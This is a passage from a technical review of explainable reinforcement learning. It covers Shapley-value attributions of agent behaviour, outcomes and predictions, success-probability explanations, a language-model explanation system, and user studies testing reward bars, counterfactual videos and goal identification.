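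Outcome contributions can also be odd, because they describe an agent acting on partial knowledge, which the real agent never does. In another small grid, an agent that knows neither coordinate has an expected return of 6.83. Knowing only the vertical coordinate lowers the return to 6.5, because it makes a wrong move more likely. Knowing the horizontal coordinate, or both, raises it to 7. The vertical coordinate's contribution is therefore about −0.17, even though hiding that input would not improve the real agent.

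People also come up with explanations for these numbers too easily. The 2023 paper explained at some length why a taxi's vertical coordinate mattered more than its horizontal one, but Beechey and colleagues later reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates.

### Did earlier work confuse the three?

The 2025 paper lists eleven earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning and says that such work often conflates behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Its own classification supports a narrower criticism, since eight of the eleven attributed the output of the policy, which is the right quantity for explaining behaviour. Saulières likewise describes SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, as being used with the state as input and the action as output.

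Those eight studies still have flaws. SHAP treats features as independent, and some of the studies averaged the numbers assigned to discrete actions, which makes no sense if action 1 is "left", 2 is "brake" and 3 is "right". None of the studies explained outcomes, but they left that target out rather than mistaking another target for it.

The criticism applies to the three studies that attributed a value function. One of them, by Zhang and colleagues, dealt with emergency control of power grids, and *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) describes its method as "explaining the actions the system undertook". The criticism also applies to work outside the list. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the chosen action's value, before or after a softmax, to explain the action. The version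 before the softmax has the battery problem. Shi and colleagues describe plain value attributions as contributions to "the choice of action", although their own grid shows why that reading fails.

Puri and colleagues, however, had already separated a feature's effect on values in general from its effect on the chosen move, so the confusion was real but not universal. It seems to be most common where the agent chooses actions by their values and people treat the value and the choice as interchangeable.

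### Filling in the hidden features

A trained network needs all its inputs, so someone has to decide what "hidden" means. *ReShap* (2026) notes that a policy is generally undefined for partial inputs and that crude masking can create states unlike any the agent has met. There are four common options:

- **A fixed value**, such as the low battery above. A special marker for "unknown" means nothing to an agent that did not train with it.
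- **Independent draws.** The program takes the hidden features from other states, whatever the known features are. SHAP does this.
- **Consistent draws.** The program uses only states that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them. SVERL mainly does this.
- **Retraining** an agent on each subset of features, as Shi and colleagues do. With 20 features that means over a million agents. Beechey and colleagues object that such agents solve different problems from the original and may not learn stable policies at all.

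The choice can change the answer completely. Suppose the corridor robot meets the obstacle only in the mornings, when its battery is always charged, and on all other visits has a low battery and a clear path. Half its visits are in the morning. For a morning visit, the contributions of battery and obstacle are:

| Quantity | Independent draws | Consistent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Value of "left" | +10 and −0.5 | +4.75 and +4.75 |
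| Value of "right" | +10 and 0 | +5 and +5 |
| Right minus left | 0 and +0.5 | +0.25 and +0.25 |
| Probability of going right | 0 and +0.5 | +0.25 and +0.25 |

With consistent draws, the obstacle appears to raise the value of the corridor it blocks, because an observer who sees it can infer that the battery is charged. The battery also gets half the credit for a choice that doesn't depend on it. Independent draws avoid both results, but they involve querying the network about a charged battery with no obstacle. The robot has never met that combination, so the network's output for it may be arbitrary.

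Beechey and colleagues prefer consistent draws for that reason. They add that neural networks tend to use every input a little, so a guarantee of zero credit for unused features is less useful than it sounds. Independent draws nevertheless seem closer to what a supervisor means by "why did it go right?", if someone has checked that the network behaves sensibly on the mixed states. Consistent draws show which features would let an observer work out what the robot will do. Either can be useful, and a caption should say which one the chart uses.

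### Faster estimates, and attributions of risk

With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each needs an average over states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace this calculation with trained networks in a method called FastSVERL. For behaviour it works as follows:

1. One network receives states with some features masked and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Several states look the same once masked, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is exactly the v(C) that SVERL needs.
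2. A second network learns to output the contributions of all features at once. Its training adjusts them until the contributions in each subset add up, as nearly as possible, to the change in v(C).
3. A final correction makes the full set add up exactly.

Prediction explanations use the same steps with estimated returns. Outcome explanations need another network that learns the return for any combination of state and known features.

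The researchers could check the results exactly in a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for each part of an outcome explanation, which allows a typical error of up to 0.1. An error that large would matter for contributions the size of the road sign's 0.25. Errors in the first network also carried over to the second.

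In a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training settled after about 1.2 million updates for the first network and 0.7 million for the second. The method therefore runs at that scale, but whether the contributions are right remains unverified, because the second network learns to match the first and nobody can compute the true values. In the small game, replacing the first network with a single randomly drawn consistent state halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact values of v(C).

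To attribute risk, Farhadyar and colleagues take the variance that their agent predicts for its return and divide it among the features. For known features $o_C$ and action a, it has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(G \mid o_C, a) = \text{Var}\big(Q(O,a) \mid o_C\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(G \mid O,a) \mid o_C\big]$$

The first part of the variance comes from not seeing the hidden features, and it disappears once the agent sees everything. The second comes from randomness that remains even then, such as an opponent's unpredictable moves. Suppose a sensor shows whether a door is open, and the return is 10 if it is and 0 if not, with equal chances. Hiding the sensor creates a variance of 25, all in the first part, so the sensor's contribution towards certainty is 25. If the return depended instead on a coin toss after the action, the variance of 25 would all be in the second part, and the sensor's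 contribution would be 0.

The EXPOSURE agent trains with random features masked, so one network both chooses actions and fills in what is hidden. If a separate network is trained to imitate an agent on masked inputs, the resulting explanations describe the imitation rather than the agent. In Minesweeper, EXPOSURE's estimates of each feature's contribution to expected return had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with the exact contributions, compared with 0.66 for a separate network. For contributions to the randomness that remains, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.64. Contributions to the uncertainty caused by hidden features were harder to estimate. In tic-tac-toe against a strong opponent, the correlation was 0.42 for EXPOSURE and 0.18 for the separate network. Rank correlation measures only agreement on the order of the features, not on the sizes of their contributions.

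### Explaining a pattern of behaviour

Each of these attributions applies to a single state, and averaging them does not explain how an agent usually behaves. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contributions to behaviour average to zero over the states the agent visits, because each contribution measures a departure from the average over those states. The same is true of its contributions to predictions.

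Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, start from the pattern itself. Their example is a music service that plays the same song, "The Final Countdown", in response to 10% of requests. Any single choice of the song may be fine, so there is nothing to explain until someone looks at many requests together. They define a *behaviour measure* as any function m that turns a policy into a number, with a higher number for a stronger tendency. Tailgating, for instance, could be

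$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\big[\,1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\,\big]$$

where D is a fixed collection of situations in which the car is close behind another. A contrastive question becomes a difference between two action probabilities. The measure contains no action value and no forecast of return, so "why does it tailgate?" turns into "why is m high?" without assuming that some value is the answer.

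Rachum and colleagues suggest adapting three existing methods to answer it. The first would find the training experiences that raised m. The second would divide m among the features with Shapley values, as SVERL does with expected return. The third would find the smallest policy change that lowers m to a chosen level. Values might still be part of an answer, for example if training steps with inaccurate advantage estimates strengthened the habit, but they would be one cause among several.

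The paper implements none of these three proposals. It does demonstrate a measure in a driving simulator, using six situations where turning or speeding up leads to a crash within two steps. During training the agent first learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. Then it learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the extra collisions.

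Choosing the situations is the difficult part. If a measure of overtaking uses moments when the next car is 20 metres ahead, it would give a low score to a policy that overtakes but waits until the car is 10 metres ahead. A policy may also never reach some of the chosen situations, and its action probabilities there can be arbitrary. And overtaking takes several actions in sequence, which a simple average over separate moments doesn't capture.

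## Putting the explanation to people and testing it

The value of 8.1 for "forward" means little to a supervisor who has not studied reinforcement learning. She does not know the highest possible value or what one unit represents. If the designer had multiplied every reward by ten, the value would be 81 and the robot would behave as before. Splitting the number by reward type or time step doesn't give it a familiar unit either.

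### Replacing the value with a chance of success

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) propose telling people how likely the robot is to complete its task after taking an action. Instead of hearing that "left" has a value of −0.181, a user might hear that going left gives the robot a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal. The researchers estimate this probability in three ways.

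The memory-based estimator counts how often the robot took an action in a state and calculates the share of those occasions that came in successful episodes. Cruz and colleagues use it as the baseline because it comes straight from experience, but that experience includes early training, when the robot behaved differently. If the robot failed in half of its first 100 episodes and in none of the next 100, the estimate for an action it took once per episode is 75%, although it now always succeeds. They also say that the method's memory use grows with the number and length of episodes. However, the printed algorithm clears its list of steps after each episode and keeps only two tables of counts, so it should need much less memory.

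The learning-based estimator keeps a second table, the same size as the table of action values, and updates it after every step:

$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,\varphi + P(s',a') - P(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here φ is 1 on the step that completes the task and 0 otherwise. The result is an undiscounted generalized value function for the event "task completed". Because a′ is the action the robot takes next in training, the estimate describes a robot that is still exploring. Larger problems need a second neural network.

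The introspection-based estimator needs no extra memory, because it converts the action value directly. It treats the value as one final reward R, discounted over the steps still to go, and computes

$$\hat P = (1-\sigma)\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R} + 1\Big)$$

where σ allows for moves that go wrong by chance. Results below 0 or above 1 are set to 0 or 1. Cruz and colleagues chose this curve to resemble the results of the other two estimators, and in general it does not give a probability. With σ = 0, a certain success ten steps away comes out as 77% at γ = 0.9 and as 98% at γ = 0.99. Now suppose a robot that still explores succeeds half the time straight after an action. Ignoring discounting, the value is R/2 if failure costs nothing, and the formula gives 85%. If failure costs as much as success earns, the value is 0 and the formula gives 0%.

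They compared the estimators on a simulated robot that had to cross a floor of six rooms. Two equally long routes led to the goal, and the four rooms along the way had exits that ended the attempt. Over 300 training episodes, the converted values typically differed from the memory-based baseline by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the learned probabilities differed from it by 10 to 13. Some of this gap may come from the baseline, because early failures affect its estimates for a long time.

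After 50 episodes, the memory-based estimates of the robot's chance of success were 48% if it first moved left, 70% if it moved right and 64% if it stayed in the room. By the end of training, all three options had similar chances. This similarity is correct, because a robot that waits can still reach the goal afterwards, but it means the probability cannot explain why the robot should move at all.

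In another test, a robot arm sorted six objects. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the arm could explain its first action by saying that grabbing an object had a 59% chance of success and moving left had 38%. Nobody compared these figures with how often the arm succeeded. The arm earned 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for finishing, so there was no single final reward to put into the formula. The 59% fits a value of 0.45 if R is the total reward of 3, but the same value would give 83% if R were the finishing reward of 1. The network's output layer was a softmax, which makes the values of the four actions add up to 1, so they could not be correct forecasts of a return as high as 3.

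A probability of success also leaves out every reward that does not affect whether the agent succeeds. The delivery robot has a 100% chance of delivering after "forward", whether it takes the dry route or crosses the wet floor. At γ = 0.7 it returns to base, which gives it no chance of delivering, so the percentages would make its choice look absurd. Cruz and colleagues say that the action values determine the policy and the probabilities only explain it. A supervisor may still find the probabilities more useful than the values, especially if she gets a separate probability for each event she cares about, such as making a delivery or crossing the wet floor.

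They tried the idea on one end-user with a real robot, as a proof of concept, and called for proper studies with people.

### Having a language model word the values

*TalkToAgent* uses five language models to answer a question. One coordinates the others and picks the explanation tool that fits the question, and another describes the resulting charts. The other three write, check and debug any code, such as an alternative controller for comparison.

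The tests measured how well the system chose its tools. With GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples in the prompt, it picked the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions. Without examples, the smallest model was right for 85%. GPT-4.1 also extracted the details of each question, such as the time and the alternative action, without error. When the system had to write new controllers, the debugging model reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the system often repeated the same mistake.

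None of this shows that the descriptions are right. The researchers read and judged a few of them but did not test them on users. The checking model examines code, not the text that the user reads. The explaining model is given a description of the water tanks and told to relate the results to them, so it can produce a plausible physical explanation that the agent's values don't support. A program can check that every number in the text matches the data and that the larger of two values is described as larger. Wording such as the "likely" in GPT-4o's Breakout summary is harder to check.

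### Tests of reward bars

User studies are uncommon in this field. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* cites a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers included a user study. Several of the existing studies tested reward decomposition.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent in a simple strategy game choose one of four areas to attack at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each choice, then saw what the agent did, along with reward bars, saliency maps (images that highlight the inputs that most affect the network), both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

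Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group. Reward bars also made a significant difference when everyone who had seen them was compared with everyone who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions and did not improve with practice. At three decision points, the group given both explanations predicted worst and the control group best. Some people given both explanations complained of having too much to take in, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

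In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people also benefit from seeing well-chosen moments of an agent's behaviour. After screening, 127 people studied driving agents and 159 studied Pac-Man agents. They saw either important moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS or random moments, with or without reward bars, and had to say which of two kinds of reward each agent prioritised.

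Reward bars improved accuracy in both settings. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars brought no significant overall gain over bars alone. Adding it may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For a driving agent that earned 8 for speed and 5 for changing lanes, people given both were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people given only the bars, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

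The task suited the bars unusually well. People had to compare types of reward, and the bars were labelled by type, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. In Pac-Man, the researchers also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, which the bars display. A participant could therefore score well by reading the chart correctly, even if the values were wrong. They may well have been, because the agents used HRA, which assumes a different future for each reward type.

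Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added the missing future. Their method, COViz, forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it carry on for a few steps, and shows a video of the result beside what the agent would normally have done. The participants again judged what driving agents preferred. In one study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the other, 49 people saw all three kinds listed below except the plain summary:

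| Explanation | Correct, 115 people | Correct, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of behaviour only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz with reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either part. Participants in the smaller study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the larger study did not have this problem and found almost the same result. The cause of the gain is less clear, because the bars-only display showed reward bars just for the chosen action, while the combined display also showed them for the second-best action. Being able to compare the bars may explain some of the improvement.

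COViz's usefulness also depends on which moments it shows. After one forced action, the driving agents often returned to their original path, so the videos of the two futures looked almost identical. Amitai and colleagues therefore chose moments where the two futures ended in states with very different values.

People did not prefer the explanations that helped them most. Of the 49 people who compared the methods, 26 ranked the combination last and 28 ranked COViz first. In the larger study, the plain summary had the highest average satisfaction (5.4 out of 7) but the lowest accuracy, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) found a similar mismatch using game images altered so that an agent would act differently. The images helped people understand agents' strategies but left them dissatisfied. Understanding the strategies better also did not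 help people choose the right agent for a job, so an explanation that helps with one task may not help with another.

### Identifying an agent's goal

The goal-identification study tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to achieve. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with its own reward:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or ghost |
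| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive |

One hundred people, recruited online, each answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. They saw a position from the game and an explanation of one agent's decision there, and picked its goal from the list. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The explanations were a video of the agent's behaviour in a similar past situation, a worded summary and chart of its expected rewards over the next 40 steps, a sentence giving its next action, and a saliency map made with Puri and colleagues' method. Each was tested with 400 answers:

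| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past episode | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward timeline | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

"With confidence" combines the answers "confident" and "very confident". Only the past episodes, which don't show action values, led to better results than guessing for every goal. Their results still varied by goal, with 69.3% correct for pills and ghosts and 40.5% for dots.

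Most of the timelines' success came from the agent whose goal was to lose a life. People identified this goal 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three agents. This agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. To tell the others apart, they had to connect the size and frequency of the expected rewards with each reward function. For example, an agent whose goal is to survive should expect 0.5 at every step, while one whose goal is to eat pills and ghosts should expect rewards much less often. The information may have been in the chart, but most people did not use it. Participants saw the timelines and the language model's summaries together, so problems with one can't be separated from problems with the other.

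When the goal was survival, people shown the next-action sentence identified it correctly 46.5% of the time. Much of that success probably came from a habit of assuming that agents want to live, since people chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 next-action questions and it was right for only 100. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. People apparently expected different parts of the screen to matter for a goal than the ones the network used.

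Confidence predicted accuracy only for the past episodes, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. For next-action sentences, higher confidence went with lower accuracy, and only 21% of the "very confident" answers were right. People also felt that they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the past episodes, despite the large difference in accuracy.

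The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether people were still paying attention partway through, that some participants found the instructions confusing, and that the agents sometimes played badly, judged by their own goals. Four questions per explanation are also too few to reveal much about any one person.

### A test procedure

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation. They suggest asking people to predict an agent's next action, its goal, its next intermediate goal, or a change to the situation that would alter its choice. Each has drawbacks. The next action is easy to score but also easy to guess, and nobody has an agreed definition of an intermediate goal. Their suggestions and the problems in the studies above lead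 to the following procedure:

1. Decide who will use the explanation and for what. If a supervisor must decide whether to stop the delivery robot, ask whether it will cross the wet floor, not which reward it values most.
2. Get the correct answers by running the agent. Do not take them from the values on display.
3. Ask about behaviour after the displayed action, in situations that people have not seen before. Include some where the agent does something surprising, since people can predict sensible behaviour without an explanation. Leave out of the explanation anything that gives the answer away.
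4. Alternatively, plant a fault in some agents and ask people to find it. Include sound agents too, so that calling every agent faulty does not earn a good score.
5. Give one group no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest a plain description of the next action as a baseline. Another useful control is a display taken from a different agent, which should lower accuracy if people are using the content.
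6. Assign people to groups at random, or show everyone each explanation in varied order. Check that they understand the task and are still paying attention.
7. Score accuracy first. Report confidence, satisfaction and time separately, and work out how often confident answers were right.

Some studies already follow parts of this. *ASQ-IT* (2023) gave people deliberately faulty agents and had them rule out, propose and verify explanations of the fault, but it had only 13 participants, too few for a firm comparison. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) varied the order of two explanation methods. For questions about why a task failed, it showed people one map with an explanation, then asked them to predict what would happen on a new map. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues,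 2023) separately measured how well 54 software engineers performed tasks and how useful they found the tool.

A study needs about 170 people in each group to distinguish 65% accuracy from 50%, if each person answers one question, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to be alike.

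### Whether people understand it and whether it is true

People can understand an explanation perfectly and still be misled by it. Suppose a test includes the two delivery robots that both have a hazard bar of 0, although only one stays off the wet floor. Someone who reads the bar as "no wet floor" will be right about only one robot, which is no better than guessing. Showing the route would help, whereas more training in reading charts would not.

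A test can separate the two problems by asking one question about the display, such as "How much hazard does the robot expect?", and one about the robot, such as "Will it cross the wet floor?" If people get the first wrong, the design or wording needs work. If they get only the second wrong, the display is false or leaves out something they need. A question about the display alone cannot reveal that the display is false or incomplete. In a task from *ReShap*, people use a readable version of a policy to work out what the agent would do, but following that version correctly does not show that the original agent would act the same way.

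The word "objective" has different meanings in these evaluations. Gyevnar and Towers use it for measures of what people do, such as prediction accuracy, while *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it for measures that need no people, such as the agent's actions and total reward. A paper can therefore report objective results without testing whether anyone understands the explanation. Evidence that the explanation is true of the agent has to come from other tests, such as comparing the agent's values with simulated returns or changing those values to see whether its action changes.

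An explanation can also show correctly why an agent chose an action but mislead people about what it will do later. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent seemed too worried about harming its own side. The bars showed large expected penalties for attacking its own side, but the trained agent appeared to do this only when it had no other option. The penalties were left over from exploration, because the agent had learned with SARSA, which includes the effects of exploratory actions in its value estimates. The agent still chose its actions by comparing these values, so the bars showed the basis for its decisions but were a poor guide to how often it would attack its own side.
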